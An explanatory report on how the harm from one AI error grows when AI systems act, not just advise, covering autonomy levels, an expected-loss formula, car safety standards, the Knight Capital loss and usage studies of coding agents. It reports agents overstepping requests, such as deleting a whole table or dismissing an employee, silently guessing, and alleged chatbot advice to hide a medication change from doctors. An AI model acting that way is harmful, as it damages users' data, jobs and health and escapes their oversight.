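# How the harm from an AI error changes when AI moves from giving advice to taking action

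## What changes when an AI system acts instead of advising

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice, such as an answer to a question or a draft of some code, a person decides what to do with it. When the system acts, it runs the code, sends the message, makes the payment or steers the car itself. Large language models, the programs trained on text that power chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly gave advice when they reached a wide public in late 2022. Companies have since connected them to tools that let them act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thirty widely used products that can act, and 24 of them were released or gained major new features of this kind in 2024 or 2025.

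Language models make mistakes both when they advise and when they act. The same mistake can either produce a line of text that someone discards or destroy a database, depending largely on what can stop the model's output before it takes effect.

### One wrong command in two settings

Suppose a software developer asks an AI model for help deleting an old test database. The company has another database with a similar name that holds customers' orders, and the model picks that one by mistake. This case is invented, though coding tools have destroyed live databases in practice. In a chat window, the mistake is only a command that would delete the customer database if somebody ran it. The developer still has to read the command, judge it correct, copy it into a terminal with access to the live server, and run it before any data is deleted.

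When the model is connected to the terminal, it produces the same command, the surrounding software passes the command to the server, and the server deletes the data. The model is as reliable as before, but a person no longer reads, judges, copies and runs the command, and each of those steps gave some protection against errors.

A developer who reads the command can notice the wrong name. In judging it, the developer can use knowledge that the model may lack, such as which of the two databases the shop depends on. Copying the command moves it to a place where the developer's own permissions apply and where the screen may well show the server's name. Copying also takes a few seconds, during which people sometimes reconsider. And because the developer chooses when to run the command, it can wait until after the nightly backup.

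These steps make the command less likely to run, but none of them is dependable. If a tired developer pastes it without reading, the chat window is hardly safer than the direct connection. The steps also don't reduce the loss once the command has run, because the same orders are gone whether the developer or the AI ran it.

An agent rarely stops after one command, though, and this can make the loss itself bigger. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an unverified assumption early in a task carries forward into every later step. An agent that has deleted the wrong database might go on to delete its backups as leftovers from the same test. A person working by hand would have had several more chances to notice the mistake. The paper adds that when an agent fills a gap with a guess, it usually proceeds without saying so or leaving a record, so no one has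 a chance to object.

They call the failure of a chatbot "informational" and the failure of an agent "operational". They say that a chat user reads the output, notices the error and discards it, and nothing outside the conversation changes. Two of their examples of operational failure come from a catalogue by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. In one, a user tells an agent to "get rid of" a single record, and it deletes the whole table. In the other, a user who thinks a human-resources agent is there to advise asks it how to manage an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. The distinction is a good one, but the description of chat is too optimistic, because it assumes that the user notices the error.

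An *error* is a wrong output or action by an AI system, whether or not it harms anyone, so the wrong name was an error even though the developer spotted it and deleted the line. An *incident* is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Errors caught before they cause harm are therefore not incidents, and neither are unreported harms. In *advisory use*, the system provides information or suggestions, and a person decides and acts. In *autonomous use*, the system acts without a person deciding on each action.

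An *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or making payments. Staufer and colleagues used a stricter definition for their index, requiring that a product be able to change things on a computer, choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls in a row unaided, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Under either definition, an agent is still in advisory use if its owner lets it draft commands but not execute them.

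### Autonomy as a setting

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, not an automatic result of better models. They define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement, and separate this from capability, which is how well the agent performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have a lot if someone gives it a simple task and leaves it running.

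They also separate autonomy from the reach of an agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator, and does so all day in the background with nobody watching, is highly autonomous and can do very little damage. The wrong deletion needs both things at once: a tool that can delete the database, and nobody between the model and the tool. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of AI agents that run computer networks and IT systems, put the two into one definition. A level of autonomy $k$ is a triple

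$$\mathcal{A}_k = (\mathcal{T}_k^{\text{read}},\ \mathcal{T}_k^{\text{write}},\ \mathcal{G}_k),$$

where the first term is the set of tools that only look things up, the next is the set of tools that can change something, and $\mathcal{G}_k$ is the set of checks that the agent cannot skip, such as a human approval or a test on a small part of the system before a full rollout. Seen this way, autonomy is a grant of authority. An operator can widen it without touching the model, by adding a tool or by removing a check.

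In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user chooses from a menu how much the agent may do without approval. In plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but does not normally edit the source code until the user approves the plan. In manual mode, it needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In accept-edits mode, it changes files in the working folder without approval. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request. In bypass mode, nearly everything runs. The user can switch between most of these modes by pressing two keys, and in current versions an interactive session ordinarily starts in auto mode. The same mistaken deletion might therefore wait for approval in one mode and run immediately in another. Because the model can stay the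 same throughout, no test of the model would detect the change.

The separation isn't perfect, because auto mode changes the model's behavior as well as its permissions. It nudges the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the model presumably guesses more often.

### Ten levels and five roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-point scale for dividing work between a person and a computer, often cited in later work on automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrowed to just one by level 4. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. From level 7 up it acts first and tells the person less and less, and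 at level 10 the person has no part.

The system moves from advising to acting between levels 4 and 5. The step from 5 to 6 looks smaller but may matter as much, because at level 6 the action goes ahead if no one responds, while at level 5 it does not.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed that a single number for a system's level of automation leaves out too much. They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The computer selects the action in both the chat window and the connected terminal, but only the terminal automates carrying it out. An error in selecting the action causes harm when the action is carried out.

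Driving automation has its own scale, but the scheme of Feng and colleagues is more convenient for AI agents because it defines each level by the role left to the user. They illustrate it by asking the same agent at every level, with the same model and tools, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They also assigned the example products to levels themselves, as of June 2025.

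| Role of the user | What the user does | How the research request goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | The agent suggests search queries and summarises reports the user has opened | Microsoft Copilot |
| Collaborator | Shares the plan and the work, and can take over at any point | The agent reads reports while the user analyses the data | OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser |
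| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly | The agent plans and does the reading, and checks its direction and references with the user | Gemini Deep Research |
| Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | The agent works alone until it needs a password, a software key or a yes to the report's format | Devin, a coding agent |
| Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent delivers a finished report | Voyager, a research agent that plays Minecraft |

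Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator leaves its user in the role of collaborator. The observer row has also gained entries since 2025. Feng and colleagues could list only research prototypes there, but Staufer and colleagues, describing the market at the end of 2025, placed the Comet browser from the search company Perplexity between approver and observer. They placed the business agents of the software firm HubSpot fully at observer once an event such as a database change triggers them.

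However, a product seldom stays on one row. Staufer and colleagues found that a single chat interface can range from answering questions, with the user as operator, to acting on websites with only the user's approval. They warn that users may not anticipate which request will set off a real action. To trace harm, it is therefore better to classify each action than each product. Three *deployment modes* are enough: the system advises, acts after approval, or acts alone. A single session with an approver-level agent includes both acting modes. The agent may open fifty web pages alone, then stop for approval before making a payment.

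The roles also obscure the difference between approving a plan and approving an action. A user in the consultant role who agrees to "remove the unused databases" has approved a sensible plan without seeing which databases the agent will delete. Even when the user is an approver, someone has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably identify them. If the rule covers payments and logins but not deletions, the agent can delete the wrong database without asking, even though the product's maker can truthfully say that it asks for approval.

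### Does harm per error rise with autonomy?

The database example suggests that, in general, the *consequence per error* rises with autonomy. This is the average harm that follows one error, calculated as the chance that the error gets through times the size of the harm when it does. Removing a person who might have caught the error should raise that chance, assuming that the person would have caught something and that nothing takes the person's place. There are cases against both assumptions.

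An AI system that only gives advice can still contribute to a death. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in California. They allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, and advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. The parents of Sam Nelson, a student in California who died of an overdose, had filed an earlier suit. They allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a supplement sold as an energy booster, according to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*. OpenAI, quoted in Engadget's *Family sues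 OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

These are the families' allegations, not a court's findings. If they are right, text alone led to two deaths, even though a person read the advice, judged it, and acted on it. That judgment failed because people often ask about drugs when they cannot assess the answer themselves, whereas a developer can recognise the name of a database. How well human judgment protects against bad advice therefore depends on who is reading. These cases show how bad the harm from advice can be, but they are weaker evidence of how bad it usually is. A chatbot with a vast number of users gives a vast number of wrong answers, and most of them presumably lead to nothing.

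The other difficulty is that a system with permission to act may make fewer errors, or have better checks around it, than one that only advises. Fewer errors could easily reduce the total harm without changing the harm from each one. An agent that errs a tenth as often does less damage overall even if each error does five times as much. Better checks bear directly on the claim that each error does more harm, because they lower the chance that an error gets through.

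Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct figures. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that did harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% in auto mode, where a classifier reviewed the actions.

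That comparison is evidence against the simple claim and deserves some weight, but it has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic published it to justify a change to its own product. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they would mislead if the safety systems flag the two modes at different rates. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, and developers may well choose manual approval for their riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when the changes affect important live systems. The comparison is between a person's approval and a classifier's, not between a check and no check, and whether the classifier does better depends a good deal on how carefully the person was reading.

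Differences in task confound almost any comparison between AI systems that advise and those that act. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the user as operator in high-stakes work, and giving agents more freedom where a wrong decision does little harm or a closed environment contains the effects. They also note that involving users can make results worse when the material is too complex for them to follow. If developers take that advice, the most autonomous systems will be the ones that can do the least harm, and Voyager's errors will still do no harm outside Minecraft. The claim is only worth testing with the task and tools held fixed, using the same agent and the same two databases, with and without a person between the agent and its actions.

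## A formula for expected harm

To compare an agent that waits for approval with the same agent acting alone, one needs to know how often it errs, how many of its errors get past whoever might stop them, and what those errors cost. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, multiply these quantities together. Their expected loss per decision is

$$L = p \times q \times s, \qquad p = P(F),\quad q = P(H \mid F, A),\quad s = \mathbb{E}[S \mid H].$$

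Here $F$ is the event that the system makes an error, $H$ is the event that harm occurs, $S$ is the size of the loss, and $A$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the system acts without people. $P$ stands for a probability, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, and the vertical bar for "given".

To derive the formula, split all decisions into those that end in harm and those that don't:

$$L = P(H)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid H] + P(\neg H)\,\mathbb{E}[S \mid \neg H].$$

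A decision that harms nobody costs nothing, so the last term is zero and the expected loss is $\mathbb{E}[S \mid H]\,P(H)$. Then split the chance of harm by whether the system made an error:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid F, A)\,P(F) + P(H \mid \neg F, A)\,P(\neg F).$$

Srivastava and Sah assume that harm only ever follows an error, which removes the last term here too. They also assume that the error rate is the same at every level of automation, which is why $P(F)$ has no $A$ in it. Substituting what remains of $P(H)$ gives the product. Multiplying by the number of decisions, $N$, gives the total expected harm:

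$$\text{Total} = N \times p \times q \times s.$$

| Factor | What it measures | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, $N$ | How many decisions the system makes or advises on | The organisation that deploys it, and its users |
| Error rate, $P(F)$ | The share of decisions in which the system errs | The developer of the model |
| Propagation probability, $P(H \mid F, A)$ | The chance that an error takes effect and does harm | The deploying organisation, through permissions, reviews and off-switches |
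| Severity, $\mathbb{E}[S \mid H]$ | The average loss when harm occurs | Nobody entirely: the stakes come with the field of use, though the deployer can limit what the system touches |

The consequence per error is the probability that the error propagates times its severity. Srivastava and Sah suggest that courts and insurers could divide liability in the same way, with the developer mainly responsible for the error rate and the deployer for propagation. This division is less clear for coding agents, since the company that trains the model may also choose the default permission mode, and the user can change it.

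### The same model with and without review

The paper's worked example is a bank that uses an AI system to decide 1,000 credit applications a month. The system errs in 3% of them, or 30 a month. Each error that does harm costs the bank an average of $50,000 in fines, legal costs and lost reputation. In a fully automated pipeline, 85% of the errors get through. If people must review every approval above $10,000, only 15% do. The expected loss per decision is then

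$$0.03 \times 0.85 \times \$50{,}000 = \$1{,}275 \quad\text{or}\quad 0.03 \times 0.15 \times \$50{,}000 = \$225.$$

Over a month, the bank loses $1,275,000 without review and $225,000 with it, not counting the reviewers' pay. The model makes the same 30 errors in both cases. To save as much by improving the model alone, the bank would have to cut the error rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

Srivastava and Sah invented all of these inputs for illustration. The 82% saving follows from their choice of 85% and 15%, so it isn't evidence of how many errors real reviewers catch. The 15% also looks optimistic, because nobody reviews the smaller loans or the refusals. Reviewers could catch 85% of all errors only if nearly all the errors were among the large approvals.

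The automation level $A$ does not affect the result of this calculation. The paper defines $A$ as the highest of three scores, which measure who decides, how hard it is for a person to override the system, and how slowly people detect a failure. Under that rule, a pipeline in which the system decides should score 1, and one in which a person approves should score at least 0.5. The example labels them 0.9 and 0.1, then assigns each a propagation probability without deriving it from $A$. Until somebody measures how the propagation probability depends on $A$, it is safer to treat $A$ as a label for the deployment mode than as a quantity.

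### How the car industry rates the same risk

Car makers have long used a similar breakdown. Under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers consider a hazard in a particular situation, such as the headlights going out on a winding road at night. They rate its severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), its exposure from E0 to E4, and its controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D brings the strictest requirements. Combinations that rank below A need only ordinary quality management.

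*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the table reduces to a sum of the ratings. If no rating is zero, a total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Adding the ratings is roughly equivalent to multiplying the factors in the formula, provided that each step up in class multiplies a factor by a similar amount.

Controllability serves as the propagation probability. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an estimate of the probability that a driver can avert the harm, so the propagation probability is one minus that estimate. An example in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that help with these ratings, shows how much controllability affects the result. A car is slowing at 40 km/h when someone crosses the lane 33 metres ahead. Experts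 rated the event E4 for exposure, S3 for severity and C1 for controllability, which gives ASIL B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but did not account for the driver's room to react and chose C3, which gives ASIL D.

The driver's attention can also change how hazardous an error is, even when the car stays the same. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety regulator, rates the hazards of lane-keeping software in a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. If the software steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, the hazard rates B when the driver is paying attention and D when the driver is not. If it steers too much, the hazard rates D either way, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver too little time. A person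 therefore lowers the propagation probability only when the error is slow enough to catch.

The two schemes differ in subtle ways. According to the automotive consultancy Kugler Maag, exposure in ISO 26262 is the chance of being in a situation where a fault could matter, so night driving counts and the number of miles driven does not. In this report's terms, that chance and controllability are both part of propagation probability. The standard also has no rating for how often the fault occurs. Engineers use its three ratings to determine how strictly they must guard against the fault.

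The classes are also coarse. C3 covers every case in which people avoid injury less than 90% of the time, so reviewers who catch 85% of errors would get the same class as no reviewers at all. The bank's two arrangements would also get the same class, although they differ by more than a million dollars a month. Such strictness may be sensible for faults that kill people, but it makes the ratings a poor source of numbers for the formula.

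### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the error rate $p$, the propagation probability $q$ and the severity $s$ can all change with automation. The expected loss is still their product, $L = pqs$, and its proportional change is the sum of theirs:

$$\frac{L'}{L} = \frac{p'}{p} + \frac{q'}{q} + \frac{s'}{s}.$$

Srivastava and Sah keep only the middle term. They conclude that automation raises loss "entirely through the harm propagation channel", but this follows from setting the other terms to zero, not from evidence about real systems.

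The error rate could rise or fall when AI moves from advice to action. Srivastava and Sah point out that a company may test a system harder before letting it act alone, and that a system handling more decisions meets more unusual cases. The instructions that go with a mode can also affect the error rate, as with the coding agent that is encouraged to continue without asking questions. If the bank's automated system erred in 1% of decisions instead of 3%, it would lose $425 per decision, still more than the $225 with review. Below about 0.5%, the automated system would be safer. So if the error rate differs between modes, the propagation probability alone isn't enough to tell which mode is safer.

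Srivastava and Sah assume that every executed error causes harm. This lets them use whether a faulty output went through, which a company can log, in place of harm, which is hard to observe. In practice, many faulty outputs cause no harm. For example, a bank can approve a loan based on a wrong income figure, and the borrower may still repay it. If only 40% of executed errors caused harm, the losses would fall to $510 and $90 per decision. The ratio between them would stay the same as long as reviewers caught harmful and harmless errors equally well. If reviewers mostly caught typing mistakes and missed the errors that lead to lawsuits, a log of executed errors would make review look far more useful than it was.

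Harm can also occur without an error, though the derivation assumes it can't. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only malfunctions, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard's implicit assumption that a system which perfectly implements its design will be safe. A second standard, ISO 21448, deals with cars that work as designed and are still dangerous. The wider definition of an error as any wrong output or action covers many of these cases, because a lane-keeping system that misreads faded paint has erred even if every part works. Some harm still falls outside that definition. If one in a thousand of the bank's correct decisions still cost $50,000, that would add about $48 per decision, which is small compared with $1,275 but about a fifth of $225.

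The assumption that severity stays fixed looks the weakest of the four. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of how agents fail, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may repeat or compound a mistake before anyone notices. Srivastava and Sah also say, in their discussion of agents, that undetected failures can increase severity as well as propagation. But their derivative holds severity fixed, and the assumption they cite for this concerns only the error rate. Severity also depends on how much of the damage someone can undo, since it counts what is left after repair.

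Severity is an average over the errors that do harm. Review changes which errors those are, so severity can change even if the stakes of every decision stay the same. When reviewers look only at loans above $10,000, the remaining errors are mostly on small loans, so the average harm should fall and review prevents more harm than the example suggests. If the errors reviewers miss are instead the subtle and expensive ones, the average rises.

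### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost about $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. Knight's software was a conventional automated trading program, so the case concerns automation in general, not AI models. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and found that the trouble began years earlier. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, which appear in the settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

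Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the program's servers but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg.

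When the market opened on August 1, orders carrying that flag reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function no longer had its counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were filled. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

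Knight had staff who could have stopped the faulty orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool that could not halt the orders. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

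The $440 million figure comes from Knight Capital (2012), in a statement the day after. The SEC put the loss at more than $460 million, and Knight Capital later reported $461.1 million including related costs. Srivastava and Sah put the earlier figure into their formula:

$$\$440\text{m} \approx P(F) \times 0.9 \times \$500\text{m},$$

where $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. Solving for $P(F)$ gives 0.98, which they read as near-certain failure each time Knight deployed software.

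Small changes to the inputs push $P(F)$ above 1, which is impossible for a probability. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, it comes out at 1.02. The 0.9 used as the propagation probability is the automation level assigned to Knight. In the credit example, the same automation level went with a propagation probability of 0.85, which would also push $P(F)$ above 1 here. The $500 million is a maximum used as an average, with no explanation of why a firm holding more than $6 billion in unwanted positions could not have lost more.

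Better inputs would not fix this, though. The left side of the formula is an average over every deployment, including those that went smoothly, while $440 million is the loss from one deployment that went wrong. Suppose that one deployment in a thousand contained an error like this, that 90% of such errors got through, and that each of those cost $460 million. The expected loss would be $414,000 per deployment, but Knight would still lose $460 million on the day an error got through. That day's loss would be the same if half of its deployments were faulty. A single loss is therefore some evidence of severity but almost none of the error rate, especially when the case was chosen because it was a disaster. Estimating $P(F)$ would require knowing how many times Knight deployed software and how many of those deployments contained a serious error.

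The paper's estimates of what Knight could have saved depend on the 0.98. In one, approval for unusual orders and a switch that halts trading within five minutes reduce the expected loss to about $74 million. Srivastava and Sah model this as a fall in propagation probability from 0.9 to 0.15. But a switch that acts after five minutes mostly makes the harm smaller rather than less likely, since the faulty orders have already gone out. Popper (2012), reporting for *The New York Times*, put the loss at about $10 million a minute. If it built up evenly, which is only a guess, five minutes would have cost around $50 million. The severity of the error depended on how long the system ran unattended, so Knight is better evidence against a fixed severity than for any particular error rate.

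### When a few cases make up most of the loss

Ten months before the disaster, Knight had a smaller accident with automated trading. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The average of the two losses is about $234 million, roughly thirty times the smaller loss and half the larger. The second accident accounts for 98% of the total. An estimate of Knight's severity made in July 2012 from its most recent accident would have been too low by a factor of about sixty.

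The credit example can hide the same problem. An average of $50,000 could mean that every harmful error costs about that much, or that 999 in a thousand cost $1,000 and one costs $49 million. The expected loss is the same, but in the second case, with 25.5 harmful errors a month, the bank would wait more than three years, on average, for a $49 million error. Its first year of records would have roughly a three-in-four chance of containing none. If so, the bank would put severity at $1,000, fifty times too low, and might reasonably conclude that the reviewers cost more than they save.

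An average also leaves out whether the organisation can survive the loss. A large insurer covering many firms might be indifferent between losing a steady $1.3 million a month and a rare $49 million, but a small bank would not be. Knight said the loss had "severely impacted" its capital.

Engineers using ISO 26262 avoid part of this difficulty by not averaging across situations. The standard requires them to give each hazard the strictest rating it receives in any situation, as Becker and colleagues did across 48 driving scenarios. Rating by the worst case would be too cautious for most office software, because almost any tool has some terrible worst case. For a system that acts alone, a hard limit on the size of the loss is often more useful than a better estimate of the average. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it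 to anything that could stop the orders.

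## How many actions AI systems take unattended

The bank in the credit example makes 1,000 decisions a month, and its error rate applies to each one. Exposure is harder to count for an agent, because a single request can set off many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, each instruction led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

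The number of actions also depends on how much the user hands over. A model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, and an instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. In sessions where the agent also made most of the planning decisions, the figure was about 16. The number of actions can therefore triple while people type the same number of requests. These averages exclude non-interactive use, such as scripts that start the agent automatically. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity, and it is presumably the least supervised.

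### Errors in a chain of steps

Suppose that each step of a task has a probability $p$ of going wrong. The chance that all $n$ steps go right is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Steps in the task | Chance of an error at 1% per step | The same if the agent catches half its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |

The model is equally reliable in every row of the middle column. But a company that counts errors per request would see its error rate rise from 1% to 63% as its staff moved from single questions to hundred-step jobs, and might well conclude that the model had become less reliable.

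Self-correction only partly reduces the risk. If an agent catches half of its errors, the number of steps after which an uncaught error becomes more likely than not doubles from 69 to 138, but the risk in a hundred-step task only falls from 63% to 39%. Reducing that risk to 1% would take an error rate of about 0.01% per step, a hundred times lower than the original 1%. The errors that the agent catches may also be the less harmful ones, because code that doesn't run produces an error message, while a command that deletes the wrong database can run without one.

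Multiplying the chances treats the steps as independent, but real steps affect each other. An agent that has settled on the wrong database may go on to delete its backups, as in the first section. Follow-on errors like this don't change the 63%, provided that 1% is the chance of an error at each step when all earlier steps have gone well, because the calculation concerns only the first error. However, a task that goes wrong contains more errors than the formula suggests.

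The 63% figure falls if errors cluster in certain tasks. In a hypothetical case, nine tasks out of ten are easy for the agent, with an error rate of 0.1% per step, and the tenth is hard, with a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%. Over a hundred steps, an easy task has about a 10% chance of an error and a hard one is almost certain to have one, so about 19% of all tasks contain an error.

Some evidence suggests that failures cluster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives each model the same set of tasks and currently runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent coin toss, all six runs would have had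 the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. These results are for whole tasks, not single steps, but they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the task rather than in bad luck.

In the invented case, clustering puts 91% of the errors in the hard tenth of the tasks, so a reviewer who could recognise hard tasks in advance could see nearly all the errors by checking only those tasks. The total in the harm formula stays the same, because the average is still one error per hundred steps.

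### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the few measurements of how closely people watch agents. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, read the context of each call and estimated how complex the task was, how risky the action was, and whether a person was involved. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions, so it also analysed Claude Code, where it can follow a piece of work from start to finish.

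Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

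The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. It suggests that users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved. That seems plausible, although a seven-day average and a gradual switch to each new model would also smooth out a jump.

Even in short turns, an agent takes around 10 actions in 45 seconds, or one every four or five seconds. This rate is a rough estimate because it combines an average from one study with a median from another, but a person would struggle to read and judge commands at that speed. Some agents also start subagents that work at the same time, so the user has several streams of actions to follow.

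Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users gradually finding a setting they prefer. The data also cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to let an agent run from the beginning, so the curve may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in the same users as they learn.

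In the sample of tool calls, people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. The share of calls with nobody involved was about two and a half times as high on the most complex tasks. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If errors are concentrated in complex tasks, people are least involved where errors are most common.

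The study covers one provider, and nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so they had Claude label the calls and checked its labels against internal data where they could. In those checks Claude was almost always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in each call. However, a customer may review the agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Many of the riskiest calls appear to be security tests, so they may not have been real actions.

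Anthropic sampled calls rather than customers, so an agent that makes a thousand calls counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single call. This weighting is right for estimating exposure, since each call is a chance for an error, but it would be a poor way to describe the typical deployment.

### Growth during 2026

The approval figures are already out of date in one respect, because on August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the classifier-reviewed auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Many users had already moved away from approving each action. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and by August, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely. A repeat of the February study would probably show far fewer approvals, and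 much of the drop would reflect the new default rather than a change in users' trust in the agent.

The number of agents at work is growing too. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate combines chip sales with a measure of how well each chip runs agents. If the number of actions had grown as fast as the capacity to run agents, the error rate per action would have had to fall by 78% to keep the number of errors level. But actions may not have grown that fast, because some chips stand idle and larger models need more computing for each action.

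Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, write that long agent sessions now dominate traffic on commercial AI systems. In an extreme case, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they all run on cheap models, which is an upper limit on supply and not a forecast of demand.

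Individual tasks are also getting longer. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this length at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

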